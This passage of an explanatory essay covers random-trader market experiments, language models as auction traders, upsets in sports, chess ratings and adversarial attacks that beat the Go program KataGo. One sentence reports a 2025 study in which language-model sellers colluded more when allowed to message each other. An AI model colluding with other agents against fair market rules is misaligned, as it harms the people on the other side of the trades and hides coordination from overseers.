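The market of five buyers and five sellers shows why unconstrained traders do badly. If they carry on until everyone has traded, the total gain is $5, whoever trades with whom, because the buyers' values add up to $30 and the sellers' costs to $25. A rule against losses prevents the worst of these trades, such as the $2 buyer paying $9. But it can't guarantee a total gain of more than $5, because the $10 buyer can still trade with the $9 seller, the $8 buyer with the $7 seller, and so on.

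Tubaro explains how the double auction narrows the range of prices. Only the highest bid and the lowest offer stand at any moment. A buyer who can pay up to $10 will tend to bid higher than one who can pay up to $4, even if both bid at random, and so trade sooner. Sellers with low costs also tend to trade early. Once these traders have left, few of the remaining pairs can make a deal without a loss, and the possible prices lie in a narrower range.

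The mistakes that still happen usually reduce the total gain only a little. If the $4 buyer gets a unit that should have gone to the $6 buyer, the total gain falls from $15 to $13. If the third trade never happens, the total can be $14. A buyer with a much lower value would reduce the gain more by taking a unit, but is also less likely to outbid anyone. Gode and Sunder (1997), in *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient*, attribute the high efficiency to rules of this kind, as long as traders follow them.

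Their work built on a 1962 argument by the economist Gary Becker. Economists usually explain why people buy less of something when its price rises by assuming that they choose what suits them best. Becker pointed out that a limited budget is enough to explain it. Suppose shoppers have $60 each and divide it at random between bread and other things, with every division equally likely. On average they spend $30 on bread, which buys 30 loaves at $1 each but only 15 at $2. How much bread one shopper buys is unpredictable, but the average over a million shoppers is very close to these figures, for the same reason that about half the molecules of a gas are on each side of its box. Tubaro quotes Becker's conclusion that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational".

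### Objections to random traders

Gode and Sunder regarded the ban on losses as part of the market's discipline, because traders who lose money can't settle their accounts. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reply that no market could enforce such a ban. An exchange can check whether a buyer has $10, but not whether the buyer values the good at only $6. The ban is therefore an assumption about how traders behave, since they must recognise and refuse bad deals themselves. Their argument seems right, though refusing bad deals is still a much weaker requirement than seeking the best one.

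Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute that prices converged. Within each period, the random traders' prices tended to end near the equilibrium because the traders who could pay the most or accept the least had already left. In the next period everyone came back and prices scattered again. The typical standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53 for random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for programs that used past trades to estimate a bid's chance of success and chose their bids accordingly. So the total gain was predictable even with random traders, but stable prices required some learning.

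Random traders can also miss the equilibrium price on average. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that this happens when supply and demand are lopsided, and that one can calculate the error in advance. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every seller has a cost of $3.10 and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition should push the price down to $3.10. Random sellers never sell below $3.10 but often sell above it, so their average price is too high, however many times they trade.

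Smith had tried a nearly identical market with students. Their prices settled about 20 cents too high, perhaps because a seller gained nothing by trading at $3.10. When Smith repeated it for real money, with 5 cents apparently serving as a normal profit on each trade, every trade in the third period was at $3.10. Cliff and Bruten then gave their random traders a simple form of machine learning, and the results came much closer to those of human traders.

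Even the efficiency result depends on details of the auction. In Gode and Sunder's version, every trade cancelled the standing bids and offers, and the programs drew new ones. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* drops this rule and finds that avoiding losses is then not enough to make the market efficient. The auction's rules still helped, since the double auction was more efficient than the other sequential trading rules tested.

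Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, argues that some market outcomes hardly depend on traders' intelligence, while others are sensitive to it. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005), in *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, compared records from the London Stock Exchange with a model in which traders place orders at random, and so use no intelligence. Across 11 stocks, the model explained 96% of the variation in the gap between the best bid and the best offer, and 76% of the variation in how fast prices wandered. It couldn't predict whether a stock would rise or fall.

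### What Smith kept fixed

The students in Smith's experiments always knew what a unit was worth to them, because it was printed on their cards. They also traded repeatedly under the same conditions, and Smith thought a real market could approach equilibrium only through some kind of learning from experience. When each person could trade two units per period instead of one, prices got about as close to equilibrium in three periods as they had in six with single units.

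In one experiment, Smith changed the rules so that only sellers could announce prices, as in a shop. He expected this to keep prices high. In the first period five buyers paid between $2.69 and $2.80, well above the predicted $2.25, but then they saw others pay as little as $2.00. They refused high offers from then on, and the average price in the last two periods was $2.12. When Smith let buyers bid again, the average moved back to within a few cents of the prediction. The buyers' and sellers' cards hadn't changed, so a forecaster who knew only supply and demand would have missed the effect of the rule.

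Changing the cards also made the forecast less accurate for a while. A class of graduate students had brought prices to within about 2 cents of the predicted $3.13 when Smith gave the buyers new cards, which raised the predicted price to $3.45. The students knew that something had changed but not in which direction. Their prices overshot to an average of $3.68, then fell to $3.52 in the next period. In real markets, supply and demand may change again before prices have adjusted to the last change.

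Smith added two other conditions, that all bids and offers are public and that traders don't collude. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), where language models acted as the traders, sellers colluded significantly more when they could send each other messages.

### Resale and bubbles

Traders in Smith's markets could not buy a unit to resell it. In 1988 Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams reported experiments that allowed resale. Choo describes the standard design in *Asset Market Experiments*. Traders begin with cash and shares, and trade for 15 periods in a double auction. After each period, every share pays a dividend of 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents with equal probability, for an average of 24 cents. The shares are worthless after the last dividend.

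A share's value to someone who keeps it is easy to calculate. With 15 dividends to come, the value is 15 × 24 = 360 cents, and it falls by 24 cents each period, to 24 cents in the last. In 14 of the 22 experiments, the price rose well above this value and then crashed. If traders had cared only about dividends, the price would have fallen in step with the value.

A trader can understand the arithmetic and still pay more for a share than its remaining dividends are worth. With ten periods left, those dividends are worth 240 cents, but a trader who expects to sell the share for 300 cents after the next dividend should be willing to pay up to 324. Whether that is a mistake depends on what other people will pay, which depends on what they expect others to pay after that. The experimenters can tell traders about the dividends but not about these expectations.

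Choo's survey reports that bubbles shrink when the same traders repeat the whole market, and grow when traders have more cash relative to the value of the shares. The number of traders seems to make no difference. Adding traders would shrink bubbles if their errors were independent and averaged out, as the motions of molecules in a box do, but here everyone is watching the same price. A forecaster could still be confident that a bubble would burst by the end of period 15, since a share can't pay more than 60 cents after that point, but would find the price in period 10 much harder to predict.

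### Language models as traders

Researchers have recently rerun both kinds of experiment with language models in place of people. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used a market with resale in which a share was always worth 14 units of cash. Each share paid either 0.4 or 1 per period, an average of 0.7, which is 5% of 14. Cash earned the same 5% in interest, and the experimenters bought back all shares for 14 after 30 periods. They ran 19 markets with people, and others with 20 copies of the same model.

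The average price in the human markets was typically about 21 units from the true value of 14. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the distance was less than 1 unit. GPT-3.5 and Grok-2 produced bubbles, but their prices were typically off by only 4 or 5 units. Gemini 1.5 Pro traded below the true value before correcting upwards. When Henning and colleagues put all six models they tested into one market, prices stayed near 14 in two of three runs, and a bubble formed in the third.

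These models date from 2024 or earlier, and later work is less reassuring. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found that language-model traders expected recent price trends to continue, as people do, and reproduced several patterns from the 1988 experiments. Changing the traders' instructions made the bubbles significantly larger or smaller, so the size of a bubble depends on the instructions as well as on the market.

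*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeats Smith's first test, which has no resale. It uses the same values and costs, with five trading periods and ten runs for each model. The table gives the results for the last period, when traders had the most experience.

| Traders | Average price | Typical distance from $2.00 | Trades (6 predicted) | Share of possible gains |
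| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smith's students | $2.03 | 7 cents | 6 | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.13 | 23 cents | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.82 | 31 cents | 3.5 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.24 | 56 cents | 4.1 | 72% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest of the three models, moved steadily towards the equilibrium, as the students had. GPT-5.4 left many profitable trades undone because its agents improved on each other's prices one cent at a time and mostly waited for the gap between bids and offers to close. Closing a $1 gap like this takes about 100 moves, and each period allowed only 300 for all 22 traders. Struski and colleagues accept that more time might have produced more trades. But Gode and Sunder's random programs, in different markets, captured nearly all the possible gains from trade without trying to make a profit.

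When language models replaced students as the traders, supply and demand still roughly predicted the price. Every model's average in the last period was within 25 cents of the $2.00 equilibrium. But supply and demand poorly predicted how many trades GPT-5.4 and Gemini would make. Someone forecasting a market run by language models would therefore need to know how those models bargain, which Smith never had to know about his students.

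### When theory allows several equilibria

All these laboratory markets had a single good, and in Smith's design each trader's value stayed the same whatever the price. A higher price could never increase demand or reduce supply, so there was only one equilibrium price, or one narrow range of them, such as $5 to $6. In a whole economy, prices also affect incomes. When grain becomes more expensive, for example, grain farmers become richer and may eat more of it themselves, so total demand for grain can rise with its price.

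In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu worked out how much economic theory implies about such an economy. Their theorem is about excess demand, the amount of each good that people want to buy minus the amount they want to sell. If everyone has well-behaved preferences and chooses the best they can afford, excess demand must have three properties. It changes without jumps as prices change. It stays the same if all prices double. Its total value is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.

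The theorem shows that assuming consumers are rational implies almost nothing else about excess demand. Any pattern of excess demand with these properties can be produced by some economy of rational consumers, at least as long as no price gets close to zero.

Suppose an economy has only grain and cloth, and let x be the price of grain, measured in cloth, minus 2. The theorem allows the excess demand for grain to be x − x³ over the range of prices we care about. If the price rises when people want more grain than there is, and falls when they want less, we get the system with two basins of attraction described earlier. A price that starts above 2 settles at 3, and one that starts below 2 settles at 1. With three or more goods, prices that adjust in this way may cycle forever.

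Tubaro reports Sunder's view that this theorem and the random traders together show that individual rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for orderly markets. Random traders can capture nearly all the gains from trade, while an economy of perfectly rational consumers can have several equilibria or an unstable one. The theorem shows that rationality alone doesn't rule out such economies, not that real economies are like this. To predict where an economy's prices will settle, an economist also needs evidence about its people's tastes and incomes. Production can also create several equilibria if a good becomes cheaper to make as more people buy it.

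## Sports: how the number of decisive events affects upsets

Most sports decide a winner by adding up smaller events, such as goals, points or rounds. A side with a slight advantage in each event becomes more likely to win overall as the number of events grows.

Suppose one side wins each event with probability 0.55, independently of the others. It can win a best-of-3 contest by winning the first two events, with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.303, or by winning one of the first two and then the third, with probability 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.272. Its total chance of winning the contest is 57.5%. For longer contests, we add up the probabilities of all the ways to win more than half the events.

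| Number of events | Side that wins 51% of events | Side that wins 55% | Side that wins 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 7 | 52% | 61% | 71% |
| 101 | 58% | 84% | 98% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

The 55% side expects to lead by 10 after 100 events, and luck typically moves the lead by about 10 in either direction. After 10,000 events it expects to lead by 1,000, while luck moves the lead by only about 100. The expected lead grows in proportion to N, the number of events, and the effect of luck grows in proportion to √N. If p is the chance of winning each event, the chance of winning the contest is roughly

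Φ( (p − ½) × √N / √(p(1 − p)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its mean.

By this formula, the 55% side needs about 160 events to have a 90% chance of winning, and the 51% side needs about 4,100. Halving a small advantage roughly quadruples the number of events needed for the same chance of winning. The same square root explains why the share of gas molecules on one side of a box is so steady, but a soccer match has about three goals, compared with perhaps 10²² molecules in the box.

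### Upsets in five leagues

In *Parity and Predictability of Competitions*, Ben-Naim, Vazquez and Redner counted upsets in more than 300,000 games from five leagues, using data up to 2005. They called a game an upset if the team with the worse record at the time won. They skipped games between teams with equal records, counted a draw as half an upset, and ignored where the teams played. An upset rate of 50% would mean that a team's record didn't help predict the winner.

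This definition counts some upsets that no fan would notice, such as a team with 49 wins and 50 losses beating one with 50 wins and 49 losses. But when the researchers left out games between teams whose win rates differed by less than 5 percentage points, the upset rates changed by less than half a percentage point on average.

English soccer had the most upsets, at 45.2%, and American football the fewest, at 36.4%. Soccer has few goals, but the number of scoring events doesn't fully explain this ranking, because American football had fewer upsets than basketball despite having far fewer scoring events. On average, teams score about 4 times in a hockey game, 7 times in an American football game and 92 times in a basketball game (Merritt and Clauset, 2013, *Scoring dynamics across professional team sports*).

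Basketball and American football have almost identical upset rates, although basketball's larger number of scoring events should make upsets far less common. If scoring events were independent and equally valuable, a favourite that wins 63.5% of its games would have to win about 56% of the events in American football, where there are 7, but only about 52% in basketball, where there are 92. The typical basketball favourite therefore seems to have a smaller advantage in each event. One reason may be that a basketball team becomes less likely to score next as its lead grows. Merritt and Clauset, who found this pattern, suggest that coaches rest their best players when ahead. In hockey and American football, the leading team becomes more likely to score next as its lead grows.

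The upset rate also depends on how evenly matched the teams are, so it isn't a fixed property of a sport. In a league of identical teams, about half of all games would be upsets by this definition, however many points the teams scored. Some leagues try to make their teams more equal. In American football, teams share revenue, stronger teams get harder schedules, and the weakest teams get first choice of new players in a draft. Ben-Naim and colleagues found that upsets there had become much more common over 40 years, while in English soccer they had become less common over 60 years.

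In *How Often Does the Best Team Win?*, Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017) estimated the strength of teams from betting odds from 2006 to 2016 instead of win records. They checked that the odds were accurate, meaning that teams given a 60% chance won about 60% of the time. They then fitted a model in which the odds of each game depend on the two teams' strengths, home advantage, and a random term for that game. With this model, they picked pairs of teams at random and calculated how likely the stronger one was to win at a neutral venue.

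| League | Upset rate (Ben-Naim and colleagues) | Stronger team's median chance (Lopez and colleagues) | Scoring events per game (Merritt and Clauset) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English soccer | 45.2% | not studied | not studied |
| Baseball | 44.1% | 56% | not studied |
| Hockey | 41.4% | 57% | 4 |
| Basketball | 36.5% | 67% | 92 |
| American football | 36.4% | 64% | 7 |

The two methods agree well. In baseball, for example, the team with the better record won 56% of the time, and the stronger team according to bookmakers' odds had a median 56% chance of winning.

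Lopez and colleagues found that team strengths were 3.6 times as spread out in basketball as in baseball. This comparison removes the luck in individual results, but it doesn't fully separate ability from chance, because the researchers measured strength by the odds of winning. Basketball teams may differ more in ability, or the same difference in ability may lead to more wins in basketball.

Baseball could make up for its closer games by playing more of them. In simulated playoffs with 16 teams, baseball needed series of about 75 games to favour the stronger teams as much as basketball does with series of seven. Our formula gives a similar answer. A team with a 67% chance of winning each game wins about 83% of best-of-7 series. A team with a 56% chance wins only 63% of best-of-7 series, but about 85% of best-of-75 series.

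### Why knockout tournaments produce surprising winners

*Are soccer matches badly designed experiments?* (Skinner and Freeman, 2009) treats a match as an experiment to find out which team is better. It assumes that each team scores at random at its own average rate, and calculates the probability that the losing team had the higher rate, given the final score. In the simplest model, the chance that the losing team was better is 25% after a 1–0 result and 6% after a 3–0 result.

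Skinner and Freeman calculated that across World Cup matches from 1938 to 2006, the average chance of a misleading result was 20% for matches that one team won. It rose to 27% when they included draws, which knockout tournaments settle by penalty shootouts. They treated these shootouts as nearly random. A team in the last 16 has to win four more matches to win the cup, so the best team's chance from there is 0.73⁴, or about 28%. Skinner and Freeman conclude that the best team wins the World Cup less than one time in three, even on very optimistic assumptions.

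This estimate is rough because it uses the average error across all matches. The best team should lose less often than that to much weaker opponents, but its opponents are likely to be stronger in the later rounds. Skinner and Freeman also checked how often three teams beat each other in a circle (A beat B, B beat C and C beat A), which could never happen if the better team always won. They found this in 17 of 147 groups of three, or 12%. Their model predicts 16%, and coin tosses would give 25%. Real matches may be slightly more reliable than the model implies, though the difference could be due to chance.

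Adding a round to a knockout tournament makes it harder for the best team to win, because that team has to win every match. Adding events to a best-of-n contest helps the stronger side, which can lose many of them and still win overall. A forecaster needs to know how the events combine as well as how many there are.

A league lets teams recover from defeats, but it takes many matches to identify the best team reliably. *Randomness in Competitions* (Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues, 2012) shows that the number of matches needed grows as the cube of the number of teams. Suppose the weaker team has the same chance of an upset in every match. In a league of N teams, two teams next to each other in strength then have win rates that differ by an amount proportional to 1/N. After each has played t matches, the expected gap in their wins is proportional to t/N, while the random variation in that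 gap is proportional to √t. The expected gap clearly exceeds the random variation only when t is well above N². Since all N teams must play that many matches, the total is proportional to N³, so a league with twice as many teams needs eight times as many matches. A knockout tournament needs only N − 1 matches, but even the weakest team may have a realistic chance of winning it.

### The same players in shorter contests

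Comparing different sports can't isolate the effect of length, because their teams and rules differ too. Tennis allows a better comparison, since the same players can meet in matches of different lengths. *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs* (Parshakov, 2026) reports upset rates from a 2018 analysis by Kovalchik and Ingram.

| Format | Upset rate |
| --- | --- |
| Fast4 (sets to four games instead of six) | 20% |
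| Best of three sets | 13% |
| Best of five sets | 10% |

Kovalchik and Ingram calculated these rates for players of different abilities by assuming each player's chance of winning a point. They didn't count upsets in real matches.

Evidence from actual changes in length is scarcer and less clear. In 2017, beach volleyball tournaments cut the number of first-stage matches per team from three to two. Parshakov reports that Di Mattia and Krumer found no detectable change in how often the favourites won. However, they studied a change in the number of matches, and each match stayed the same length.

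### The effective number of events

So far we have assumed that events are independent. This is a reasonable approximation in the sports that Merritt and Clauset studied, because they found little or no evidence that scoring once makes a team likely to score again very soon. They contrast these sports with chess, where players make many small decisions and early moves constrain later ones.

Counter-Strike is a video game in which two teams of five fight a series of short rounds. Treating the rounds as independent is a poor assumption because teams earn money in each round and spend it on weapons for later ones, so the winner of one round is often better armed in the next. Parshakov collected results from 72,576 professional games, called maps, and used 39,546 in the main analysis.

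The scores show how strongly the rounds depend on each other. In the older format, each half had 15 rounds. If rounds were independent, 38% of halves would finish 8–7, but only 20.5% did. One team would win at least 12 rounds in only 4% of halves, but this happened in 16.2%.

We can convert this extra variation into an effective number of events, which is how many independent events the correlated ones are worth as evidence. If each of N events has variance v, and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their total is

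Nv + N(N − 1)ρv = Nv × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The first term is what independent events would give. The second comes from the N(N − 1) ways to pair one event with another. The variance of the average is therefore v[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N, and setting it equal to the variance of the average of M independent events, v/M, gives

M = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

M never exceeds 1/ρ, however many events there are. After allowing for differences in team strength, Parshakov estimates ρ at about 0.074 for Counter-Strike, so M can't exceed about 13.5. The table applies this value to the side that wins 55% of events, using the normal approximation.

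| Number of events | Effective number | Chance of winning if independent | Chance of winning if ρ = 0.074 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 7.4 | 65% | 61% |
| 101 | 12.0 | 84% | 64% |
| 1,001 | 13.3 | 99.9% | 64% |

Increasing the number of decisive events from 101 to 1,001 cuts the chance of an upset from 16% to less than 0.1% if the events are independent, but makes almost no difference if they are correlated.

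Parshakov's model helps explain the ceiling, because it assumes that a team's chance of winning a round varies from map to map but stays the same throughout each map. For a team that averages 55%, a correlation of 0.074 means that this chance has a standard deviation of about 13.5 percentage points, so it falls below 50% on about 36% of maps. On those maps the usual favourite is the weaker side, and playing more rounds would make it more likely to lose.

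Playing more maps would help the stronger team much more than playing longer ones. Suppose the teams divided the 1,001 rounds into 77 maps of 13 rounds, and a team's performance on each map was independent of its performance on the others. The 1,001 rounds would then be statistically equivalent to about 530 independent rounds, and the team expected to win 55% of rounds would have about a 99% chance of winning more rounds overall.

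The 1,001-event figure is an illustration, since Parshakov estimated the correlation from halves of only 12 and 15 rounds. He points out that the data do not show whether rounds far apart are as strongly correlated as neighbouring ones. If the correlation fades with distance, a long contest would favour the stronger side more than the table suggests.

### What happened when Counter-Strike got shorter

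In September 2023, professional Counter-Strike cut the regular length of a map from 30 rounds to 24. Valve, the game's publisher, said fewer rounds were now enough because fewer of them were one-sided. The leading player ropz predicted "even more random results".

To test this, Parshakov measured how much a difference in the teams' ratings changed the expected half-time score, relative to how much scores varied for teams with the same ratings. If rounds were independent, cutting a half from 15 rounds to 12 would lower this ratio by 10.6%. With the correlation between rounds that Parshakov estimated, the predicted fall is only 5.2%, because the lost rounds would have added little new information.

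The relationship weakened by about 10% over the full period from 2022 to 2025 (95% confidence interval 1% to 18%), which is consistent with the effect of the shorter format alone. In the ten months around the change, however, it weakened by 35% (interval 19% to 48%), more than the shorter format can explain.

The shorter format arrived at the same time as a new game engine, which changed how players move, how weapons behave and how teams earn and spend money. Starting on the defending side had been worth about one extra round per half, and that advantage disappeared. Parshakov can't separate the effects of the engine from those of the format, and only three of the 43 weeks in the shorter comparison included maps in both formats.

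Even the larger fall had a modest effect on who won. For two teams with a typical difference in ratings, the favourite's share of first-half wins fell from 55.7% to 53.7%, counting a draw as half a win. Shortening alone would have reduced it to 55.4%.

### Luck and depth

An upset can happen because the two sides were nearly equal or because a much weaker side got lucky. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, try to distinguish these cases. In their model, the chance that one competitor beats another is

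α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−βs))

where s is the difference in their skill, on a scale where a typical pair is 1 apart. The luck parameter, α, is the fraction of contests that a coin toss decides. The depth of competition, β, is the number of levels of skill between a typical pair, with a level defined as a gap at which the better competitor wins 73% of the time when luck is zero. If α is zero, a competitor who is vastly weaker almost never wins. If α is 0.2, even the weakest wins at least 10% of the time.

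Jerdee and Newman fitted the model to results from sports and games, and to social hierarchies among people and animals. The animal data record which individual won encounters such as fights. A university department "wins" when another department hires someone who trained there. The last column gives the formula's result for a typical pair.

| Competition | Depth (β) | Luck (α) | Chance of an upset |
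| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scrabble | 0.68 | 0.09 | 35% |
| Basketball | 1.01 | 0.13 | 30% |
| International soccer | 1.73 | 0.04 | 16% |
| Computer science hiring | 4.25 | 0.01 | 2% |
| Dogs | 8.74 | 0.11 | 6% |
| Mice | 26.5 | 0.25 | 13% |
| Hyenas | 100.6 | 0.02 | 1% |

Upsets are more common in the sports because the competitors are closer in skill. Jerdee and Newman think this is because people prefer to watch and play matches whose results are hard to predict. Soccer's figure is much lower here than in the English league, probably in large part because national teams differ more in strength than clubs in the same division. Jerdee and Newman also left out draws.

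They found stronger evidence of upsets by clear underdogs in many social hierarchies than in sports. Among the mice, even a far more dominant animal would lose about one encounter in eight. For most of the sports, the data are consistent with no luck of this kind. But the estimates overlap, and there is very little luck among the hyenas or in university hiring. Luck is also harder to measure in sports because very unequal opponents rarely meet.

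Depth depends partly on how many events we count as one contest. A forum post, *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth*, points out that a match of ten chess games is "deeper" than a single game by a definition like this, although it takes the same skill. If two players are one level apart, the better one has a 73% chance of winning a single game and a 91% chance of winning a best-of-7 match. A player would need to be 2.3 levels better than the opponent to have a 91% chance in a single game.

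Repetition can also reduce the effect of luck. If a very dominant mouse loses one encounter in eight, and each result is independent, it will lose a best-of-7 series less than 1% of the time. But if it loses because it is ill that day, it may lose every encounter.

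## Chess, Go and pinball: forecasting a stronger player's win

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing "Mr. G", a grandmaster who isn't a contender for the world title. Yudkowsky plays too poorly to tell their levels apart. If he had to guess either player's next move, he would name whichever move looked best to him, regardless of who was playing. So his belief that Kasparov is better doesn't affect his forecast of any move. It only makes him expect the game to end in one of the vast number of positions where Kasparov has won.

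Yudkowsky can forecast the result because he knows Kasparov is trying to win and trusts that he is good enough to do it. The passenger on the ride to the airport likewise knows the driver's destination and trusts the driver to get there, and doesn't need to know where in the city the ride begins. Yudkowsky finds this remarkable because the usual ways of predicting how a process ends also predict the steps in between.

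The same goes for Stockfish, the chess program that Yudkowsky and Soares use as their example on If Anyone Builds It. They would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but not to predict that it would win. If we had a one-in-three chance of guessing each move, our chance of guessing all its moves in a 40-move game would be about 1 in 10¹⁹.

They also ask how we can know more about the winner than about the moves, when the rules of chess are public and the moves determine the winner. They answer that nobody can work out everything that follows from the rules, but a stronger player has worked out more of it. We expect a beginner who gives away a rook to lose, but if Stockfish gives one away, we suspect that we have missed something in the position.

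### Why chess suits the argument

We know how strong chess players are because they have played many games. The Elo system turns their results into ratings. A player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Kasparov's rating peaked at 2851, so against a Mr. G rated 2500 he would expect to score 88%. That makes him a clear favourite, though Mr. G would get some draws and an occasional win.

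The gap between Stockfish and people is much larger. The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives Stockfish a rating of 3700, compared with a human record of 2882. The formula gives the human record holder about one point in 112 games, probably from two draws, according to the post. This estimate is rough because chess programs earn their ratings mostly against each other, so the two scales may not match.

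A stronger chess player's win is also easier to predict because the rules stay the same throughout the game, both players agree on what counts as a win, and there are no dice. Each game has dozens of decisions, so small advantages add up, as they do in sport.

The forecast can also reverse if the players start with unequal forces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* considers AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind with an estimated rating of 3500. If a pawn is worth about 200 rating points, starting without a queen would reduce AlphaZero's effective rating to about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it reliably. This is a crude estimate, not a result from games, and the rating points per pawn may not stay constant for larger handicaps. A smaller handicap may not be enough for a human to win. In 2020 the program Komodo beat Hikaru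 Nakamura, one of the world's best players, after starting two pawns down.

A stronger player's win can be predictable even if that player has flaws. The Stockfish post shows a position where White has extra pieces but no way to break through. A human can easily see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White until its search gets close to the point where the rules declare a draw. A commenter explains that such positions are rare, and that the developers test every change by having Stockfish play against itself. Detecting these positions hasn't added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The flaw hardly affects a forecast of Stockfish's next game, unless the opponent is trying to reach such a position.

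### Beating KataGo without being good at Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned mainly by playing against itself.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversaries, to beat the Go program KataGo. Each adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo that didn't learn from its losses. The adversary could see the output of KataGo's neural network for any position but couldn't look inside the network.

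A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the earliest adversary tricked KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't look ahead. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against passing too soon, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the new version.

Another adversary, trained against the protected version, found a deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo misjudges the danger and often estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until a move before the capture.

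This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo searched about 4,000 positions per move, which the researchers estimate is enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

The adversary is bad at ordinary Go. Tony Wang, a novice on the research team, beat it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to *Human games*, a page on the team's website. The test was slightly unfair to the adversary, because it chose its moves as if Wang would play like KataGo, but the team expects it would have lost anyway.

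No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. The adversary's 97% score against KataGo implies a rating about 600 points above KataGo's, which is already higher than any human's, yet the adversary loses to a novice. Wang and colleagues contrast this circle of wins with a 2020 argument by Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues that games like Go have fewer such circles as players get stronger.

People can use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a team member ranked one level below the top amateur rank, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on a popular Go server. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but KataGo had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won a game in which KataGo started with nine extra stones. A top professional with that advantage would almost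 never lose to anyone.

A skill gap therefore depends on the opponents a player has faced. A long winning record is good evidence that the player will beat similar opponents, but little evidence that they will beat one who has spent months looking for a flaw. Many enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo after its release in 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them.

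### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's main developer, David Wu, started about 0.1% of its training games in positions where an opponent was carrying out the ring attack. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired program, the adversary won 47% of their games with a slightly different version of the attack.

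In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two repairs of their own. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a new Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, to test whether KataGo's network type caused the weakness. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and a figure from the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

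| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo in 2022, before the repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

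Every repaired program in the table could still lose to an adversary trained against it. The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the table doesn't show whether KataGo's defenses were getting better or worse. All the attacks in the table involve rings. Another adversary found a new attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move.

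The repairs made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096.

Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may learn a way of evaluating groups that works in its own games but fails badly on rings. By contrast, a person can easily teach a novice to defend against the attack.

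### What it cost to find the flaw

One can still argue that the stronger player's win is easy to predict, because these attacks required unusual conditions. According to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*, the researchers' program played over a million games to find the blind spot. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo also never adapted during the attacks, whereas most opponents would change their play after losing a few games the same way.

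This is a good reply, and the experiments partly support it. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. In their nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. They suggest a defence that keeps updating while an adversary searches for a weakness, so that the adversary has no fixed target. A weaker player who meets a stronger one only once, with no copy to practise on, has little chance of finding a flaw by such a search.

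But once one player has found the flaw, others can learn to exploit it. Pelrine learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, so he didn't need to play a million of his own. He also used it to win six of nine games against Leela Zero, a Go program the adversary hadn't trained against. So a forecaster who relies on a long winning record should also ask whether anyone has been able to practise against the favourite, and whether the favourite would notice and adapt.

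### Two stones in 2026

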